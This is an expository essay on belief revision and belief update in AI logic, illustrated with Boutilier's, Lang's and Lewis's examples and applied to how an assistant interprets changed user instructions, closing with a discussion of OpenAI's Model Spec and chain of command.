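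Time stamps don't determine which belief the agent should give up. Lang represents Tuesday's news as the statement that Alice or Bob is not in post on Tuesday. The agent could accept this and keep every persistence assumption by deciding that Alice had never been head. Instead, it gives up persistence first and so keeps its beliefs about Monday. This is clearly right here, since nobody can resign from a post they never held, but the formula leaves out the fact that the news was about a resignation.

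The assistant from the invoice example has the same choice. It believes that the rate was 100 in week 1 and that rates persist, and it learns that the rate in week 4 is 120. It can give up the belief that rates persist and conclude that the rate has changed, or give up its belief about week 1 and conclude that the rate was 120 all along. Time-stamped statements let it express both possibilities, but it still needs a ranking to choose between them.

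*Belief extrapolation (or how to reason about observations and unpredicted change)* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, 2011) develops a form of time-stamped revision for agents that make observations at several times and must work out what changed between them.

### Explaining an observation before predicting from it

Persistence assumptions imply that changes are rare but don't specify what causes them. Boutilier's event-based model includes causes, so a database can explain Fred's new salary by a raise or promotion. The model has difficulty when no event could have produced the reported change. Suppose the database places Fred in Finance, which caps salaries at $80,000, and a report gives his new salary as $90,000. No event could have given him that salary in Finance, so the sensible conclusion is that he works in Purchasing. The database then has to revise its beliefs about his department as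 well as update his salary.

*Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) combines revision and update. In its opening example, a warehouse program believes from yesterday's forecast that it is snowing on Route 1, so it expects several trucks to be late. One of them arrives on time. Either the truck got through the snow quickly or it never snowed. If the second explanation is more plausible, the program should stop believing that it snowed and expect the other trucks to be on time too.

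In generalized update, an explanation consists of a starting world, an event and an outcome. The agent gives each of these a rank, where 0 is the most plausible, and adds them up:

rank of explanation = rank of starting world + rank of event in that world + rank of outcome given both

The agent adopts the explanations with the lowest total that fit the observation, and believes whatever is true in all of their outcomes.

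Boutilier illustrates this with a woman who believes she left her book on the patio (rank 0), although she may have left it inside (rank 1). The grass and the book were dry when she last knew. Since then, it may be that nothing happened (rank 0), that it rained (rank 1), or that the sprinkler came on (rank 2). Both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, but only rain wets a book on the patio. Each event has a single certain outcome, so the outcomes add nothing to the total ranks.

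| Where the book was | Event | Total rank | Grass now | Book now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patio | Nothing | 0 | Dry | Dry |
| Inside | Nothing | 1 | Dry | Dry |
| Patio | Rain | 1 | Wet | Wet |
| Patio | Sprinkler | 2 | Wet | Dry |
| Inside | Rain | 2 | Wet | Dry |
| Inside | Sprinkler | 3 | Wet | Dry |

If she sees only that the grass is wet, the best explanation is that it rained while the book was on the patio, so she concludes that her book is wet. If she also learns that the book is dry, two explanations tie at rank 2, and she no longer knows where she left it. If the sprinkler were even less likely, at rank 3, the best explanation would be that it rained while the book was inside, and she would change her mind about where the book was before the grass got wet.

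Boutilier proves that the agent can reach the same beliefs by taking the steps in a different order. It first works out how every world in its ranking might have developed, then revises the resulting ranking by what it observes. This resembles the planning cycle Lang describes, in which an agent acts, predicts the effects, receives feedback and revises its prediction.

The agent has to carry its whole ranking forward, including worlds that it doesn't believe in. Suppose it believes that a liquid is an acid and dips litmus paper into it, which turns red in an acid and blue in a base. It predicts red, but the paper turns blue. If the agent carried forward only the predicted world, with an acid and red paper, and then revised by counting changes as Dalal does, it would change only the colour and conclude that an acid had turned the litmus blue. If it also carried forward the less plausible world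 in which the liquid was a base, in which the paper would be blue, it would correct its belief about the liquid. Hunter and Delgrande (2011), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, likewise warn that revision and update can interact in complicated ways when an agent with mistaken beliefs acts.

Ordinary revision is a special case of generalized update. If "nothing happened" is the only possible event, every world stays as it was, and the agent picks the most plausible worlds that fit the observation. Boutilier also presents ordinary update as a special case, in which the agent treats each starting world as either fully plausible or impossible. That assumption alone doesn't produce ordinary update, because an agent that is unsure whether the liquid is an acid or a base, and sees the paper turn red, will still rule out the base if it compares all explanations together.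 To satisfy U8, it would have to find the best explanation for each starting world separately and keep all of them.

### Right at the time or mistaken all along

An agent that can reconstruct the past can also assess its own earlier beliefs. *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, by Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, describes such an agent. The situation calculus is a logical language for reasoning about actions, in which a situation is a snapshot of the world together with the history of actions that led to it.

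The agent considers a number of situations possible, ranks them by plausibility, and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. When it performs a physical action, such as walking into another room, it updates its beliefs by replacing each situation with the one the action would produce. When it performs a sensing action, such as checking a light, the world stays the same, and the agent revises its beliefs by discarding every situation in which the sensor would have given a different reading. If it discards all of its most plausible situations, its beliefs depend on the most plausible ones left.

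The agent also keeps track of what it used to believe, just as a database can record when a fact was true separately from when someone entered it. When the agent comes to believe the opposite of an earlier belief, it concludes that the earlier belief was right at the time if the world has since changed, or mistaken if the new information is a correction.

Shapiro and colleagues prove the second half of this for any action that doesn't affect the statement. The statement is false in every situation the agent now finds most plausible. Since the action can't have changed it, the statement was already false in the situation just before each of these. The agent remembers believing the statement then, so it concludes that its belief was wrong. The proof doesn't apply to an action that makes the statement false, because the statement may well have been true until then.

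Their example has two rooms with the lights on in both. The agent is in room 2 but believes that it is in room 1 and that the light there is off. It has one sensor that detects whether the light is on in its current room and another that detects whether it is in room 1.

| What the agent does | What it then believes | What it thinks of its previous belief |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the light, which is on | It is in room 1, and the light there is on | It was mistaken about the light |
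| Checks whether it is in room 1, and it isn't | It is in room 2, and the light in room 1 may be on or off | It was mistaken about where it was |
| Walks into the other room | It is in room 1, and the light there may be on or off | It was right that it was in room 2 |
| Checks the light, which is on | It is in room 1, and the light there is on | It had no belief about the light to correct |

In the second and third rows, the agent changes its belief about which room it is in, but it regards only the belief it abandons in the second row as an error. An agent can also misjudge its own mistakes. In the first row, it takes the reading from room 2 to be about room 1, so it changes its belief about the light in room 1 instead of its belief about its location. In the second row, it discovers where it is and is left with no belief about the light in room 1.

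This account makes the strong assumptions that sensors are always accurate and that the agent never readmits a situation it has discarded. If a reading fits none of the situations the agent considers possible, it ends up believing everything, contrary to K∗5, and can't recover. Shapiro and colleagues keep the plausibility ranks fixed because their attempts to let them change caused problems with the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. In one scheme, an agent could believe that a light was off yet expect that checking it would convince the agent that the light was on. In *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque later let an agent change its beliefs about what actions do and what its sensors report.

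The agent also always knows which action has just taken place, so it can tell a change from a correction by whether it walked or looked. An assistant that reads "The rate is 120" can't tell from the message whether its belief in a rate of 100 was right at the time or mistaken all along. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) models a situation closer to the assistant's. Its agent assigns a plausibility to every action and every state at each point in time, so it can be unsure both what the rate was and whether it changed.

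## Whether revision and update are two different operations

None of the revision or update postulates mentions time or change. Katsuno and Mendelzon introduced the idea of a changing world when they explained the purpose of their update postulates. Bonanno calls the contrast between a static and a dynamic world "just an interpretation of the axioms". If he is right, revision and update may be less distinct than their usual descriptions suggest.

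Bonanno shows that, leaving U8 aside, if update must satisfy the optional postulate U9, which makes all worlds comparable, then the revision postulates are the update postulates with two of them strengthened. K∗4 strengthens U2, under which an input the agent already believes changes nothing. K∗8 strengthens U9 by removing its restriction to agents that consider only one world possible.

### Imitating revision with an update operator

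In *Revision vs. Update*, Peppas, Nayak and colleagues (1996) proved that for any revision operator and any consistent belief state K, there is an update operator that gives the same result for K whatever the input. In their words, revision functions "are nothing but a special kind of update operator".

Such an operator is easy to build. Revision uses one ranking for the whole belief state, while update needs a closeness ordering for each world. For each world w in the belief state, the ordering can run as follows:

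1. w itself
2. the other worlds in the belief state, all level
3. every remaining world, in the order of revision's ranking

This ordering is legitimate for update because w is closer to itself than any other world is. If the input is true in some worlds of the belief state, update keeps those worlds and replaces each of the others with worlds in the belief state where the input is true, which leaves the same worlds as simple addition. If the input is true nowhere in the belief state, update replaces every world with the lowest-ranked worlds where it is true. In both cases, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as it would after revision.

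Bonanno's two-room example works the same way. The agent believes that the lights in rooms A and B match and then learns that B is lit, either from a camera snapshot or by watching a robot go in. Bonanno models both cases with the same worlds and initial beliefs, changing only which world with B lit is nearest.

| World the agent considers possible | Nearest world with B lit (snapshot) | Nearest world with B lit (robot) |
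|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | Both on | Both on |
| Both lights off | Both on | Only B on |

The snapshot column follows the recipe above. The agent moves each world separately, as in update, but concludes that A is lit, as in revision.

### Supposing and learning

Bonanno reaches the same result as Peppas and colleagues through conditionals. In his models, an agent believes "if B is lit, A is lit" when, for each world it considers possible, A is lit in all the nearest worlds where B is lit. The agent believes something after an input exactly when it already believed the corresponding conditional. An agent that believed the conditional above therefore believes that A is lit after the input "B is lit". Bonanno proves that this account covers every update operator and every revision operator.

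Revision has two properties in a stronger form than update, and the friends looking for a pharmacy illustrate both. Suppose some of them are already in a pharmacy. Under revision, the others must join them, because worlds in the belief state that fit the input count as nearer than any outside it. Now suppose nobody is in a pharmacy and they need one that is open late. If the pharmacy they had all chosen is open late, revision requires them to stick with it. Under update, a friend whose nearest pharmacy closes early may go to one that nobody had been heading for. Bonanno accepts, on the basis of Katsuno and Mendelzon's examples, that both requirements are unsuitable for update in general.

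Bonanno also argues that both operations can describe supposing something instead of learning it. He imagines a colleague, Louis, who he believes is sociophobic and so missed yesterday's party. If Bonanno supposes that Louis went, he concludes that Louis was anxious and left early, and he changes none of his beliefs about Louis. If he learned that Louis went, he would have to find an explanation. Perhaps Louis takes medication or was never sociophobic, and in either case he may have stayed late. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that the AGM theory describes reasoning for the sake of argument. Bonanno suggests that if Levi is right, artificial intelligence needs a more suitable theory of how agents respond to new information.

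The example doesn't show that the revision postulates fail for learning, because the postulates leave open how an agent ranks worlds outside its belief state. Someone who learns that Louis went can satisfy them all by ranking worlds where Louis is medicated as more plausible than worlds where he is anxious. Supposing and learning may require different rankings. Bonanno presents his interpretation as one that works, but doesn't argue that it is the correct one.

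### Ranking whole histories

Friedman and Halpern fit both operations into one framework by having the agent rank complete histories, which they call runs. A run specifies the state of the environment and the agent's observations at every moment. After each observation, the agent discards the runs that contradict it and keeps the relative plausibility of the others, which is called conditioning. The agent then believes whatever is true in the most plausible runs that remain. Revision and update both work by conditioning but start from different assumptions.

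| | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | Basic statements never change their truth value | Any sequence of worlds is possible |
| Initial ranking | Any two sets of runs are comparable | At the first moment two runs differ, the one with the smaller change is more plausible |
| Observations | Carry no information beyond being true | Carry no information beyond being true |
| Change of belief | Conditioning | Conditioning |

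Under update's ranking, the agent believes that surprising events happened as late as possible. Friedman and Halpern illustrate this with an example from Boutilier. A woman parks her car with a full tank at time 1, is indoors at time 2, and finds the car where she left it at time 3. At time 4 she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband may have borrowed the car while she was indoors, but that would put an unusual event at time 2. If the fuel instead vanished after time 3, nothing unusual happened until then, so under update she believes that it vanished.

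U2 contributes to this result. Nothing she observed at times 2 and 3 was news to her, so her beliefs at time 3 are the same as at time 1. Update works only from current beliefs, so she can't go back and reconsider time 2. Katsuno and Mendelzon don't model sequences of changes, so Friedman and Halpern concede that their own framework is partly responsible, but they consider it the most straightforward way to capture the idea behind update. An assistant that updated its belief about a contract rate this way would date the rise to just before it heard the news, even if the client had signed weeks earlier.

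Friedman and Halpern also prove that correct beliefs stay correct under update if the observation is informative enough, meaning that no world that fits the observation is nearer to the old world than the actual new world is. They find this condition plausible for databases but less reasonable for artificial intelligence, especially for reasoning about actions.

The assumption about observations is strong for both operations. Suppose a woman is seldom in her basement, but her children often leave the light on there. The light being on is poor evidence of where she is, but if she sees it on, she must be in the basement.

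Revision and update become even more similar when each statement specifies a time. Friedman and Halpern take a system that performs update and replace each basic statement with a series of statements, each about a particular time. The new system describes the same process and meets nearly all their requirements for revision. The exceptions are that some histories may not be comparable and that the agent can observe only what is true at the present moment. They conclude that much of the difference between the operations lies in the language used to describe what happens, and that revision is to some extent the more general of the two.

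Peppas and colleagues, by contrast, made revision a special case of update. The two results are compatible because Peppas and colleagues consider a single belief state and statements without times, whereas Friedman and Halpern let the agent revise its beliefs about a whole history.

### Gaps in the update postulates

The recipe for imitating revision also explains why some update operators give revision's odd answer in the book-and-magazine example, that the magazine must be on the table. Aravanis constructs one such operator by changing the ordering for the world where only the book is on the table, so that the world where only the magazine is on the table is nearer to it than the world where the table is empty. The postulates allow this ordering.

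Aravanis blocks such operators with a relevance condition adapted from one that Rohit Parikh proposed for revision in 1999. An update must not change anything the input is not about. In terms of closeness, if the facts that change in one world are only some of those that change in another, the first world is nearer. The empty table is therefore nearer than the table with only the magazine on it, so every operator that meets the condition gives the sensible answer.

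The condition is too strict when one change causes another. In Winslett's living room, moving the television off a duct should make the room less stuffy, although the instruction didn't mention the air. Aravanis therefore proposes a version that accounts for rules about which changes cause others.

Herzig and Rifi tested ten update operations against Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates and found that most of the operations violated most of the postulates. They mainly blame the postulates, arguing that all but one of those violated are undesirable. They also argue that an agent updating by "this or that" shouldn't read it as "one but not both", and give this as another reason to reject two of the postulates. They consider only two of the ten operations satisfactory. A theorem about operators that meet all the update postulates therefore leaves out many of the update operations researchers have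 proposed.

Friedman and Halpern find a problem with U8 as well. Suppose an agent thinks that Mr. Bond may be dead and then sees him alive. The agent should discard the worlds in which he was dead, but U8 doesn't allow this.

The postulates also leave repeated updates largely unconstrained. *On the Logic of Theory Change Iteration of KM-Update, Revised* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a book, a cup and a toy, all on the right side of a table. An agent instructs a robot to move the book or the cup, or both, to the left. The agent concludes that exactly one of the two is now on the left and that the toy is still on the right. It then instructs the robot to put the cup on the left. The postulates allow the agent to conclude that the cup is on the left and the book is on the right, and to no longer have any belief about where the toy is.

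This can happen because, when the book alone starts on the left, the postulates allow the nearest world with the cup on the left to be one where the toy is also on the left and the book no longer is. Aravanis's condition would rule this out if it applied at every step, because moving only the cup changes fewer facts.

Belief revision has a similar gap, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed in 1997 with four more postulates. Fang and colleagues carry these over to belief update.

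| What the postulate requires when two inputs arrive in turn | Compatible with the revision postulates | Compatible with the update postulates |
|---|---|---|
| If the second implies the first, the agent ends up as if it had received only the second | yes | no |
| If the second contradicts the first, the agent ends up as if it had received only the second | yes | no |
| If the second alone would make the agent believe the first, it believes the first after receiving both | yes | yes |
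| If the second alone would not make the agent reject the first, it doesn't reject the first after receiving both | yes | yes |

Fang and colleagues also give a case in which the rule for contradictory inputs is wrong for update. An agent doesn't know where the book and the cup are. It has a robot put both on the left and then move the cup to the right. The book should still be on the left, but the rule requires the agent to forget the first instruction and have no belief about where the book is.

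The rule is easier to defend for revision than for update. If one report places both objects on the left and a later report about the same moment places the cup on the right, the first report was wrong, and the agent has some reason to distrust all of it. In the update case, moving the cup back does not undo the first instruction's effect on the book. The rule is disputed even for revision, and Fang and colleagues cite several counterexamples.

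### One belief state or many

The result of Peppas and colleagues holds for one belief state at a time. Each belief state has an update operator that imitates revision, but that operator may no longer do so when the agent's beliefs change. In the two-room example, the recipe makes the world with both lights on the nearest alternative to the world with both off, because the agent considered both worlds possible. But an update operator attaches each ordering to a world, whatever else the agent believes. Suppose another agent uses the same operator and knows that both lights are off. When the robot enters room B and turns on the light there, this agent would conclude that the light in A had come on too.

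Areces and Becher (2012) explain in *Analytic AGM Revision* that the revision postulates barely constrain how an operator's results for different belief states are related. Using one revision operator for a particular belief state and a different one for all the others would still satisfy the postulates. U8 is entirely about how results for different belief states are related, so a comparison at a single belief state leaves out the postulate that most distinguishes update. Bonanno doesn't count U8 as a real axiom, since his models already treat each world separately.

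Areces and Becher also prove that revision can reverse which of two agents believes more. Suppose one agent believes only that light A is on, another believes only that light B is on, and a third believes that both are on. All three then receive the input "the lights are not both on". The table uses Dalal's operation for revision and Forbus's for update.

| Belief before the input | Belief after revision | Belief after update |
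|---|---|---|
| A is on | Only A is on | Exactly one is on |
| B is on | Only B is on | Exactly one is on |
| Both are on | Exactly one is on | Exactly one is on |

The third agent starts with all the beliefs of the other two. After revision, it can't believe everything the other two believe, because one believes "only A is on" and the other believes "only B is on". The revision postulates determine the first two agents' results, so this happens with any revision operator. It can't happen under U8, because the worlds the third agent considers possible are among those that each of the others considers possible. Its outcomes are therefore among each of theirs, and it still believes everything they believe. So no single operator can satisfy both sets of postulates for every belief state if the language has at least two independent statements.

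Revision can use the same world-by-world orderings as update, even if the two are different operations. Areces and Becher construct revision from these orderings and can reproduce any AGM revision for a single belief state, but across different belief states they need two additional postulates.

The result of Peppas and colleagues also excludes the case of contradictory beliefs, which revision can recover from but update can't. Friedman and Halpern don't consider this an advantage of revision. They argue that an agent with contradictory beliefs finds every world completely implausible, so it makes little sense for the agent to rank some worlds above others.

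A more practical difference is that revision can treat the input as evidence about other facts, while update under Aravanis's relevance condition changes only beliefs about the facts the input concerns. Aravanis states the condition for single worlds and proves that it extends to every belief state, so an agent that meets it never changes its beliefs about the magazine because of an input that is only about the book. This is sensible when a robot has moved the book, but it would be a mistake after the camera snapshot, which showed only room B but also let the agent infer that room A was lit. The condition therefore suits Lang's view of update as predicting the result of an action.

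To choose between revision and update, an agent has to know whether an input is evidence about an unchanged situation or the result of a change. Friedman and Halpern ask, in a footnote to the car example, how the agent is supposed to know which operation is right. The postulates don't determine this, because the same statement can be the input to either operation.

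## Applying the distinction to instructions

An order nearly always changes something, even when the user is only correcting a mistake. Before the message "The rate is 120", the assistant had to bill at 100, and afterwards it has to bill at 120. The assistant needs to know what changed, because if it asked only whether anything had changed, it would answer yes to almost every new order and would hardly ever revise.

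### Circumstances, wants and rules

A new instruction can concern the circumstances, what the user wants, or the rule in force, which is what the assistant is currently instructed to do. In the invoice example, the contract rate is a circumstance, the user may want to bill whatever the contract allows, and the rule in force for the first three weeks was to bill at 100. At least four histories could explain "The rate is 120".

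| What happened | Circumstances | What the user wants | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user misread a contract that always gave 120 | Unchanged | Unchanged (the contract rate) | Changes from 100 to 120 |
| The client agreed to pay 120 from week 4 | Changed | Unchanged (the contract rate) | Changes from 100 to 120 |
| The contract always gave 120, and the user has decided to end a discount | Unchanged | Changed (the full rate) | Changes from 100 to 120 |
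| The user ordered 120 in week 1, but the assistant noted down 100 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged (120 all along) |

The correction reading fits the misread contract because the order that user gave in week 1 did not match what they wanted. The reading is a claim about this mismatch and doesn't imply that the rule in week 2 was 120. The assistant was under orders to bill at 100 that week, and it did.

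The change reading fits both the client's agreement and the end of the discount, although only the end of the discount involves a change in what the user wants. If the assistant noted the wrong figure, the message is a reminder, and the assistant should revise its belief about the rule, but the user made no mistake and has changed nothing.

Legal theorists also separate a rule from what it requires in particular circumstances. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) describes legal rules as the product of acts by authorities, who add rules, remove them or alter their effects. It distinguishes these rules from the obligations that follow from them. If the user's order in week 1 had been "Bill at the contract rate", the rate the assistant was obliged to bill would have risen from 100 to 120 when the client agreed to pay more, without a new order.

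### An order as an act

Revision and update both take as input a statement that is true in some worlds and false in others. An order such as "Copy Legal" is neither true nor false, so neither operation can take it directly. Both also require the agent to believe the input, but an assistant that receives "Copy Legal" has not learned that it will copy Legal. The assistant first has to turn the order into a statement, such as "the user wants Legal copied" or "the assistant is required to copy Legal". The choice matters because a user can require something by mistake without wanting it.

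*A problem about permission* (David Lewis, 1975) describes how orders change what someone is required to do. Lewis imagines a game in which a master gives orders to a worker (whom Lewis calls the Slave) while a third player looks on. At any moment, some worlds are permissible. Some are also accessible, meaning they share the actual history so far and differ only in how it continues. A command that A is true if A holds in every world that is both accessible and permissible, though Lewis accepts that readers may prefer a label other than "true". When the master gives the command, the set of permissible worlds shrinks to make it true. The onlooker can use the same sentence to inform someone of the worker's duties, but then the set stays the same and the sentence may be false.

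Let P be the set of permissible worlds and [A] the set of worlds where A is true. After the command, the permissible worlds are those in both sets:

P ∩ [A]

This is the same calculation as simple addition for beliefs, and it also fails when the new item contradicts an earlier one. Suppose the master orders the worker at dawn to carry rocks all day, then at noon orders a lighter task for the afternoon. No accessible world satisfies both orders, so the worker has no permissible way to act. Lewis blames the master for not permitting the lighter task before commanding it. He adds that the players could agree to treat every such command as containing a tacit permission. Users of assistants rely on a similar convention when they write "Bill at 120" without first writing "You may bill at 120."

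A permission adds some set S of worlds where A is true, which makes the permissible worlds P ∪ S, the worlds in either set. The command then removes every world where A is false:

(P ∪ S) ∩ [A] = (P ∩ [A]) ∪ S

When the master has changed his mind, P ∩ [A] contains no accessible worlds. S alone therefore determines what the worker may do afterwards, and Lewis found no general rule for choosing S.

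In his example, the worker is under orders to carry rocks every day and never to drink the master's wine. On Thursday the master says that the worker may take Friday off. S can't include every world where the worker is idle on Friday, because in some of them he is also idle on Saturday or drinks the wine. But if S contained only one world, the worker would have only one permitted way to spend his day off, down to the minute. If S contains the worlds most similar to those that were permissible before, the worker may have to spend Friday lifting weights in a gymnasium, because that is similar to carrying rocks.

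Lewis also considers keeping a list of requirements and striking out whichever ones conflict with the permission. This works if the list has one entry for each day, because only Friday's entry is struck out. It fails if the list has one entry for all the week's mornings and another for all its afternoons, because both entries conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out frees Saturday as well. The two lists permit the same worlds before the master speaks, so the difference comes only from how the requirements are divided into entries.

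A ranking of worlds from nearly permissible to wholly unacceptable would settle which ones to admit, much as a plausibility ranking determines how an agent revises its beliefs. But Lewis asks where the ranking comes from and how it changes from one order to the next. In his later work on "scorekeeping" in conversation, Lewis lets the master's remarks change this ranking too. It shifts to make whatever the master says about it true, but several shifts could do that, and this doesn't determine which one happens. Yablo later returned to the question of what else a permission makes permissible, in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*.

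Some cases may have no right answer. In an example Lewis takes from Thomas Cornides, a child may play only after doing homework and may watch television only after playing. A parent then says that the child may watch television without doing the homework. Lewis thinks that even someone who knew everything relevant about the family might be unable to tell whether the child may now skip both the homework and the playing.

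The game cannot represent the correction reading. It tracks what is permissible, and the noon order has the same effect whether the master has thought of something more urgent or had meant to assign the lighter task at dawn and misspoke. The commands also apply only to accessible worlds, which all share the same past, so a noon command cannot change what the worker did that morning. To represent a correction, the game would need a separate record of what the master wanted.

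### Three messages about Finance

Suppose the assistant's notes from a meeting record that exactly one of two departments, Legal and Finance, should get a copy of a monthly report, but not which one. Each world here is a way the requirement could be. The assistant considers two worlds possible, one in which only Legal should get a copy and one in which only Finance should. The user then sends a message about Finance.

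If the message is "I never wanted Finance copied", it is about a want that has stayed the same, so the assistant revises its beliefs. It keeps whichever of the two worlds fits the message, discards the other and concludes that Legal should get a copy.

"From now on, make sure Finance is not copied" sets a requirement for the future, whatever the requirement was before. It isn't evidence of which department the user had in mind at the meeting, so the assistant updates each possible world separately. If only Legal was to get a copy, nothing changes. If only Finance was, the smallest change leaves nobody on the list. The assistant has to allow for both results, so it doesn't know whether to copy Legal.

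"Stop copying Finance" presupposes that Finance has been getting copies. If the assistant takes this to mean that Finance was the department on the list, it has to revise its beliefs and then update them, much as Lang's observer does on seeing Bob leave the office. It first rules out the world where only Legal was on the list. It then takes Finance off the list in the remaining world and concludes that neither department should get a copy.

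| Requirement before the message | After "I never wanted Finance copied" | After "From now on, make sure Finance is not copied" | After "Stop copying Finance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Legal | Only Legal | Only Legal | Ruled out |
| Only Finance | Ruled out | Neither | Neither |
| What the assistant concludes | Copy Legal | Don't copy Finance; Legal is open | Copy neither |

Unlike in the invoice example, the reading here affects what the assistant does next, because the notes connected the two departments. If the assistant knows that Finance was not the one, it can infer that Legal was, but if it takes Finance off the list, it can't infer that Legal is on it.

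These results depend on what "exactly one" means in the notes. So far it has described what the assistant happens to know, but it could also be a standing rule that every report must go to exactly one department. A list with neither department would break that rule, so removing Finance requires adding Legal, and after any of the three messages the assistant should copy Legal. The same is true if the user ordered the assistant to copy one department and let it choose which. The two worlds are then the permissible courses of action in Lewis's game, and a command not to copy Finance leaves only the one in which the assistant copies Legal.

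"Stop copying Finance" is also ambiguous. The user may have noticed Finance on last month's email and be complaining that the assistant copied the wrong department. In that case, the message presupposes that the assistant copied Finance, not that the user wanted it to, and Legal should have received the copy all along.

### Whether wants are revised or updated

People sometimes change what they want because their beliefs change. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, give the example of someone who wants to eat a plate of sushi and then learns that the fish is old. The sushi hasn't changed, so this person revises their beliefs and no longer wants to eat it. In another example, someone wants to go for a walk until it starts to rain. The weather has changed, so this person updates their beliefs and stays at home.

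Lang and van der Torre argue that in both cases one kind of preference stays fixed. The person with the sushi ranks complete states of the world as follows:

1. eating fresh sushi
2. not eating, whether the sushi is fresh or not
3. eating sushi made from old fish

Learning about the fish changes which states are plausible, but not this ranking of how desirable they are. To decide whether they want to eat, the person compares the most plausible states in which they eat with the most plausible states in which they don't. At first they compare fresh sushi with no sushi, and prefer to eat. After learning that the fish is old, they compare old sushi with no sushi, and prefer not to.

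The misread contract is like the sushi example, and the client's agreement to pay more is like the rain example. In both cases the user wanted to bill the contract rate throughout. Ending a discount may be more like a third example, in which someone tires of their favourite brand of mustard and comes to prefer another. Their taste has changed, and with it their ranking of complete states, although the mustard is the same and they have learned nothing new about it. In an earlier version of the paper, Lang and van der Torre also allowed for preferences that evolve by themselves.

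People can also reverse a preference without having been wrong about anything. Suppose a user who has no idea whether it will rain asks for a table in the garden, because a dry evening outside would be best. The user then reads a forecast of rain and asks for a table indoors. The first request didn't rest on a belief that it would stay dry, so the user has no false belief to correct, and the weather hasn't changed. Lang and van der Torre show that such news can reverse a preference if the person compares the best plausible outcomes of each option, or the worst ones. It can't if the person prefers an option only when all its plausible outcomes beat all those of the alternative. This second result assumes that the news doesn't change the relative plausibility among the worlds that fit it, or among those that don't.

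Under belief revision, an agent that learns something compatible with its beliefs keeps them all, but a person who learns something compatible with their beliefs may still change what they want. An assistant that receives a reversed instruction therefore shouldn't assume that either the user made a mistake or the world changed.

### How the want is described

Whether a want has changed often depends on how someone describes it. Suppose a user tells the assistant to send the report to Dana, who leads the project. Dana then leaves the company, Priya takes over, and the user writes, "Send it to Priya." If the user wanted the report to go to Dana, the want has changed, but if the user wanted it to go to whoever leads the project, only the circumstances have changed.

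| What happened | Described as "send it to Dana" | Described as "send it to the project lead" |
|---|---|---|
| Priya replaced Dana as project lead | The want changed | The want is the same, and a different person now fits it |
| Priya was the lead all along, and the user had confused the two | The instruction named the wrong person from the start | The want is the same, and the user was wrong about who fitted it |
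| Dana still leads the project, but the user now prefers Priya to have it | The want changed | The want changed |

Lang and van der Torre make the same point about the sushi, calling it a question of "language granularity". The ranking of states stays the same if the language can express both whether the person eats and whether the fish is fresh, but it reverses if the language can express only whether the person eats. They also discuss Fenrong Liu's example of Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery. Her win changes the world if the model includes her and her bank balance, but if the model leaves her out, the change is in her tastes.

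Whether a user has changed their mind depends on how specifically we describe what they want. If the description is general enough, almost no change counts. A user who wants "whatever is best for the project" wants the same thing before and after any reorganisation, and probably before and after ending a discount too. If the description is as specific as sending the report to Dana's old email address, what the user wants changes whenever the address does. Neither description is wrong. To choose the right level, the assistant needs to know why the user named Dana, and it can't learn that by comparing the wording of the old and new instructions.

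The description also affects what the assistant should do if nobody sends a new instruction. An assistant that knows the report is for the project lead can send it to Priya as soon as it learns that she has taken over, whereas one that knows only Dana's name has no reason to.

### Instructions as evidence and as authority

An assistant could follow instructions because they are evidence of what a person values, or because someone with the right to give them has done so. Maranhão and colleagues describe a similar debate about law, over whether an action's legal status depends on moral considerations or on the content of an authoritative act, which people can identify without moral argument.

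Belief revision and update apply fairly directly if instructions are evidence from which the assistant forms beliefs about what the user wants. Suppose the user has confirmed the rate of 100 in three separate messages and then writes 120 once. On this view, the earlier messages still count, and the assistant may reasonably suspect a typing error. If instructions instead bind because the user gave them, the latest one replaces the old one, however often the user repeated it. The two views also differ on an order to send the report to Dana when she has left and the user hasn't mentioned Priya. Treated as evidence, the order suggests that Priya should now have the report, but if it binds because the user gave it, it still names Dana.

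Lewis argues against relying on purposes alone to explain why a permission to rest on Friday doesn't extend to Saturday. The explanation would be that a free Saturday doesn't serve the purposes for which the master gives orders. Lewis objects that a worker who knew those purposes well enough could ignore the orders and serve the purposes directly, while a worker who didn't know them couldn't work out what the permission covered. Orders would be both useful and intelligible only if the worker knew just enough about the purposes and not too much, and Lewis finds it hard to believe that the practice depends on such a delicate balance.

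This balance is less far-fetched for an assistant than Lewis suggests. An assistant may know that reports usually go to whoever leads a project and still not know which projects the user wants reports on. It can then use what it knows to interpret the order, but not to replace it. Lewis's argument is stronger against an assistant that believes it understands the user's purposes completely, because no order from the user could then restrain it.

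OpenAI draws on both views in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a new version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to do more than interpret specific instructions. They should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation of this approach.

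The authority of instructions comes from what OpenAI calls the chain of command. In an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), this chain governs how a model should prioritise and reconcile multiple instructions. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with a later one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

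Mowshowitz also quotes the new version's most direct passage on the conflict between evidence and authority. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

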